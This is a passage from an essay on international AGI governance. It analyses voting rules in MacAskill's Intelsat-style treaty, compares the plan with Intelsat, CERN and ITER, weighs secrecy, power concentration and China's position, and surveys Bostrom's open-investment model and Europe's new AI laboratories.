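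Suppose the United States wants to deploy a new model, and the other eight founders hold equal shares of about 1.9% each. If Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and Germany agree, the proposal has the support of six founders but only 61.4% of the votes, so it needs another 5.3% from other shareholders. If all nine founders agree, they have 67% and need no other votes. But four of the small founders, with 7.5% between them, can stop the deployment even if every other shareholder supports it.

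The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix leaves out the test of six founders and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that rule, a Gulf state that bought 15% of the shares could side with the United States and outvote all eight allies.

Companies could buy shares but not vote. If only voting shares count towards the total, every share a company buys increases the American percentage of the vote.

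| Who buys the 23% | American share of the votes | Further votes needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all of it | 52% | 14.7% |
| Countries and companies buy half each | 58.8% | 7.9% |
| Companies buy all of it | 67.5% | None |

The last row would also apply at the start, before anyone bought any of the 23%. Under the main plan, the United States would still need five other founders to make a major decision, but under the draft treaty it could make every major decision alone, including changes to the treaty. Capping the American vote at 52%, no matter who bought the remaining shares, would prevent this.

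The major decisions include:

- which company develops the AGI;
- limits on the values and behaviour that developers build into it, such as a ban on loyalty to one country or person;
- when to deploy a model, release its weights or let a company sell it;
- who may join, which outsiders are in good standing, and how to enforce or amend the treaty.

A policy on when it is safe to build more capable models would also need two-thirds of the votes. Other priorities appear to be ordinary decisions, so the United States could choose which abilities to develop first and how much to spend on safety research, unless the safety policy covered these. Its allies would have more say over how a finished model behaves than over what the project works on next. This is deliberate, as Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that other countries can get most of the benefits of a joint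 project from real influence over a small number of decisions.

Countries in good standing would have very little say. Half of their 10% would be divided equally and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, India would get roughly 0.9% and Kenya less than 0.1%. New Zealand, with five million people, would have about twice India's share, but would have to pay for its share. Only countries that had contributed more than 1% of the investment would sit on the governing board, so India's free shares would not give it a seat.

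### What Intelsat achieved

Intelsat is evidence that a joint project can move quickly. The American government committed itself to a global satellite system in May 1961 and signed an agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in August 1964. The first satellite launched in 1965, and the network reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. Comsat, the American company that managed it, raised $200 million from investors, about $2 billion in today's money. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives this history and explains the voting rules that MacAskill adapted.

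The United States began with 60.1% of the votes in Intelsat, but important decisions also needed the support of members with another 12.5%. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. In practice, most decisions were unanimous. The first agreement was temporary. A permanent one, negotiated from 1969 to 1971, took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

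MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But Europe accepted poor terms in 1964 partly because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. AGI could widen the American lead in AI, which would give the United States little reason to give up votes.

The politics were also easier in the 1960s. The United States chose a joint project without much foreign pressure, because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly. Today the White House rejects global governance of AI, and private companies own nearly all the chips. Satellites also had less military value than AGI would, and armed forces could build separate systems for secret work. However, American AI developers depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories,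 while Intelsat's American engineers needed no foreign technology. This gives the allies more bargaining power than they had in 1964.

### What CERN and ITER achieved

Twelve European countries founded CERN by treaty in 1954, when many of their best scientists were leaving for the United States. Its researchers confirmed the existence of the Higgs boson, and one of its staff invented the World Wide Web. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, credit CERN's success partly to stable public money, independence from industry and a single main site. They lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories that wants a similar institution for AI.

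CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994. It cost more than four billion Swiss francs and started running in 2008, and CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. Physicists could wait 18 years because no company was racing to find the particle first. They could also publish everything, while an AGI laboratory would have to protect its most important results from theft.

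ITER, the fusion project in southern France, is better evidence that rivals can work together. The United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, South Korea and the European Union signed its founding agreement in 2006, and Russia remained a member after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The cost has risen from an early estimate of about €5 billion to more than €20 billion, and the planned start has slipped from 2025 to 2034. Members make many of the parts in their own factories, which spreads the work but makes the machine harder to assemble.

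No government expects ITER to give another member a sudden military advantage, so a nine-year delay is expensive but not frightening. In AI, however, Chinese models can catch up with American ones in less than a year.

### Slow decisions and leaks

To avoid delay, MacAskill proposes letting the United States decide most things and leaving research to companies. This should prevent arguments over every experiment, but deployment is a major decision, so six governments might have to approve each new model. They could agree in advance on tests that a model must pass, then vote only on difficult cases. Setting up the project is a bigger obstacle. Intelsat's members needed two years to set it up after Congress passed the necessary law, and an AGI treaty would have to settle much more.

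Bostrom doubts that an international laboratory could keep secrets, especially with staff from nearly 200 countries. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that the United States kept the nature of the Manhattan Project secret from 1942 to 1946, although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. Even if the public did not know, Soviet spies passed on details of the bomb's design, and for AI it matters more to keep secrets from rival governments than from the public.

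A small group of allies would have fewer leaks than a world laboratory, and a single project would give thieves fewer organisations to attack. But MacAskill's plan spreads data centres among the founding countries to guard against an American takeover. If nine sites each had a 2% yearly chance of theft, the yearly chance of a theft from at least one of them would be about 17%, compared with 2% for a single site. The founders would therefore have to trade off the risk of theft against the risk of a takeover by one of their own members.

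### Concentrated power

A project that built AGI first and could stop anyone else from building it might become more powerful than any government. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) argues that such a project could turn into a world government without anyone planning it. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the project might be able to disarm other states and sabotage their AI work.

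They conclude that a coalition of democracies would be safer than one country. In their simple model, any democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If four leaders all had to agree, the chance would fall to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. This assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent, which is doubtful among close allies. It also assumes that all four have a veto. Under the Intelsat-style rules, the American president could make ordinary decisions alone, which might include appointing managers and guards. The six-founder test gives much better protection, as long as the people running the project follow its rules.

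A purely American government project would have no foreign veto. Competing companies spread power more widely as long as none is far ahead, but MacAskill and Hadshar expect a government to step in if one became too powerful. MacAskill still tentatively supports a joint project, though he has become more hesitant since he first wrote the plan and isn't currently developing it further. He now thinks that AI may improve itself less dramatically, and that ordinary commercial incentives may lead companies to work out how to keep AI under control.

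### China and the rest of the world

The nine founding countries have less than a tenth of the world's people, and MacAskill admits that the arrangement is unjust to most of the rest. He argues that the United States would not accept a smaller share of power, so the realistic alternative is for it to act alone. A UN project would be fairer, but it would probably take longer to create, and a deadlock in the Security Council could paralyse it.

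China could join as an investor, but it would have almost no power. Even if it bought the full 23% and won the votes of every country with reserved shares, it would have 33% of the votes, just short of the third needed to block the founders. It would also have to stop its own large training runs while a US-led project pursued a commanding lead. Katzke and Futerman warned that this kind of lead gives rivals a motive to attack. A key to the shared kill switch would be more valuable to China than a promise to respect its sovereignty, which might not reassure Beijing because nobody could enforce it against a project with superintelligence.

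MAGIC would avoid part of this problem if the United States and China sponsored it together, as Hausenloy and colleagues suggest. But it would be difficult to get the two governments to share their most valuable technology when they struggle to define an AI incident.

### Whether a laboratory distracts from limits

Some critics think governments should agree on red lines and then set up an inspection agency, instead of discussing joint laboratories. They argue that a new public laboratory is politically possible but would trail the best companies and do little for safety. They think merging all the leading companies would help more but is very unlikely. In their view, enforcement and political will are scarcer than research.

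This is a strong argument against a public competitor presented as a safety measure. Bostrom doubts that any CERN-style project now feasible would gain a commanding lead unless states also agreed to stop their own projects. The argument applies less to MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI, which both include limits on outsiders. But those limits need inspectors who can find hidden training runs, so governments would have to do much of the work on verification before either project could have a monopoly. A modest safety research laboratory could develop the inspectors' tools, and it would cost far less than a competitor to OpenAI.

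### Open global investment

Bostrom, one of the philosophers behind the race model, would leave AGI development to companies and let people anywhere buy shares in them. He calls this open global investment and regards today's industry as a rough version of it, since anyone can already buy shares in Alphabet and Meta. There could be one AGI company or several. The host government, probably that of the United States, would regulate them for safety but promise not to nationalise them.

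Some shares could carry more votes than others. In Bostrom's example, an ordinary share has one vote, while special shares have ten or 1,000. People everywhere could buy ordinary shares, and countries that accepted rules for responsible AI could get access to shares with more votes. Even a rival such as China might be able to own up to 20%. Its leaders would then have a financial reason to want the American company to succeed, though Bostrom doesn't expect this to end China's own AGI work at present.

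The plan needs no new treaty and little public money, so it could begin immediately. Bostrom also thinks property rights may protect foreigners better than a treaty would. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, but the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, even from foreign shareholders. One of his examples shows that payment may not make up for the loss. The United States seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1877, in breach of a treaty, and in 1980 the Supreme Court awarded them $100 million. They have refused the money because they want the land. Foreign investors who lost control of an AGI company might also find money a poor substitute.

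Bostrom compares the fairness of his model and an American government project using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. Global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. An AGI project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. Open investment is therefore a little less unequal, but it still gives most power to the rich. Intelsat for AGI would at least reserve some shares for every country in good standing, even those that couldn't pay.

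Profits would be taxed mainly in the United States, which is one reason other governments might prefer a joint organisation. A LessWrong reader also objected that the model would enormously reward founders and early investors who had made AI more dangerous. Higher taxes could recover some of that money. The most serious weakness for safety is that several companies could keep racing, and Bostrom takes no position on whether governments should merge them. If the companies were merged, open investment would need the same ban on outsiders as the joint projects.

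### How far Europe has got

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a "CERN of AI". Since then, Europe has started several smaller projects.

RAISE, a virtual institute for AI in science, is the project most directly compared to CERN. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) describes it as the planned "CERN for AI", but CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research* says it will work as a distributed network, with €107 million in funding. Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind have since promised support, and Mistral is building a large physics model with CERN, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*.

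The Commission is also planning up to seven very large computing centres, called "gigafactories". ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that they could receive up to €10 billion in public money, with decisions due by early 2027. Only about €1 billion of the Commission's own share was available this summer, according to a Vietnamese press report, Tiền Phong's *7 siêu nhà máy AI trị giá hơn 30 tỷ euro*. The rest depends on the next EU budget.

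The European Commission chose a group led by the Italian company Domyn to build a European frontier model, according to *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (Pala, 2026). The model will be open and cover all 24 official EU languages. The prize was up to 2.5% of the computing capacity of Europe's shared supercomputers for one year, according to Key4biz's *AI, la strategia Ue per creare un ecosistema digitale “Made in Europa”*.

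Hoos and Irgens complain that the gigafactories and the science programme have little in common with CERN, since neither is based on a treaty between states or brings researchers together in one centre. The newest project, the European Future AI Initiative, is closer to CERN. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched it on 2 December 2026 as a non-profit laboratory that will hire its own researchers. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* puts its initial resources at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chip company AMD, would provide €800 million of this over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help, whereas CERN relies on public money to protect its independence.

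The seven countries are also considering giving the laboratory 100 million hours of chip time a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, less than an eighth of the number OpenAI used for Astra. The laboratory's budget is about a thirtieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues thought Europe would need, so its models are unlikely to match the size of the leading companies' models. It plans to study new training methods, simulations and AI that can predict how physical scenes change, and its managers will choose the first projects. The founders want open science but have not decided whether the laboratory will publish its model weights.
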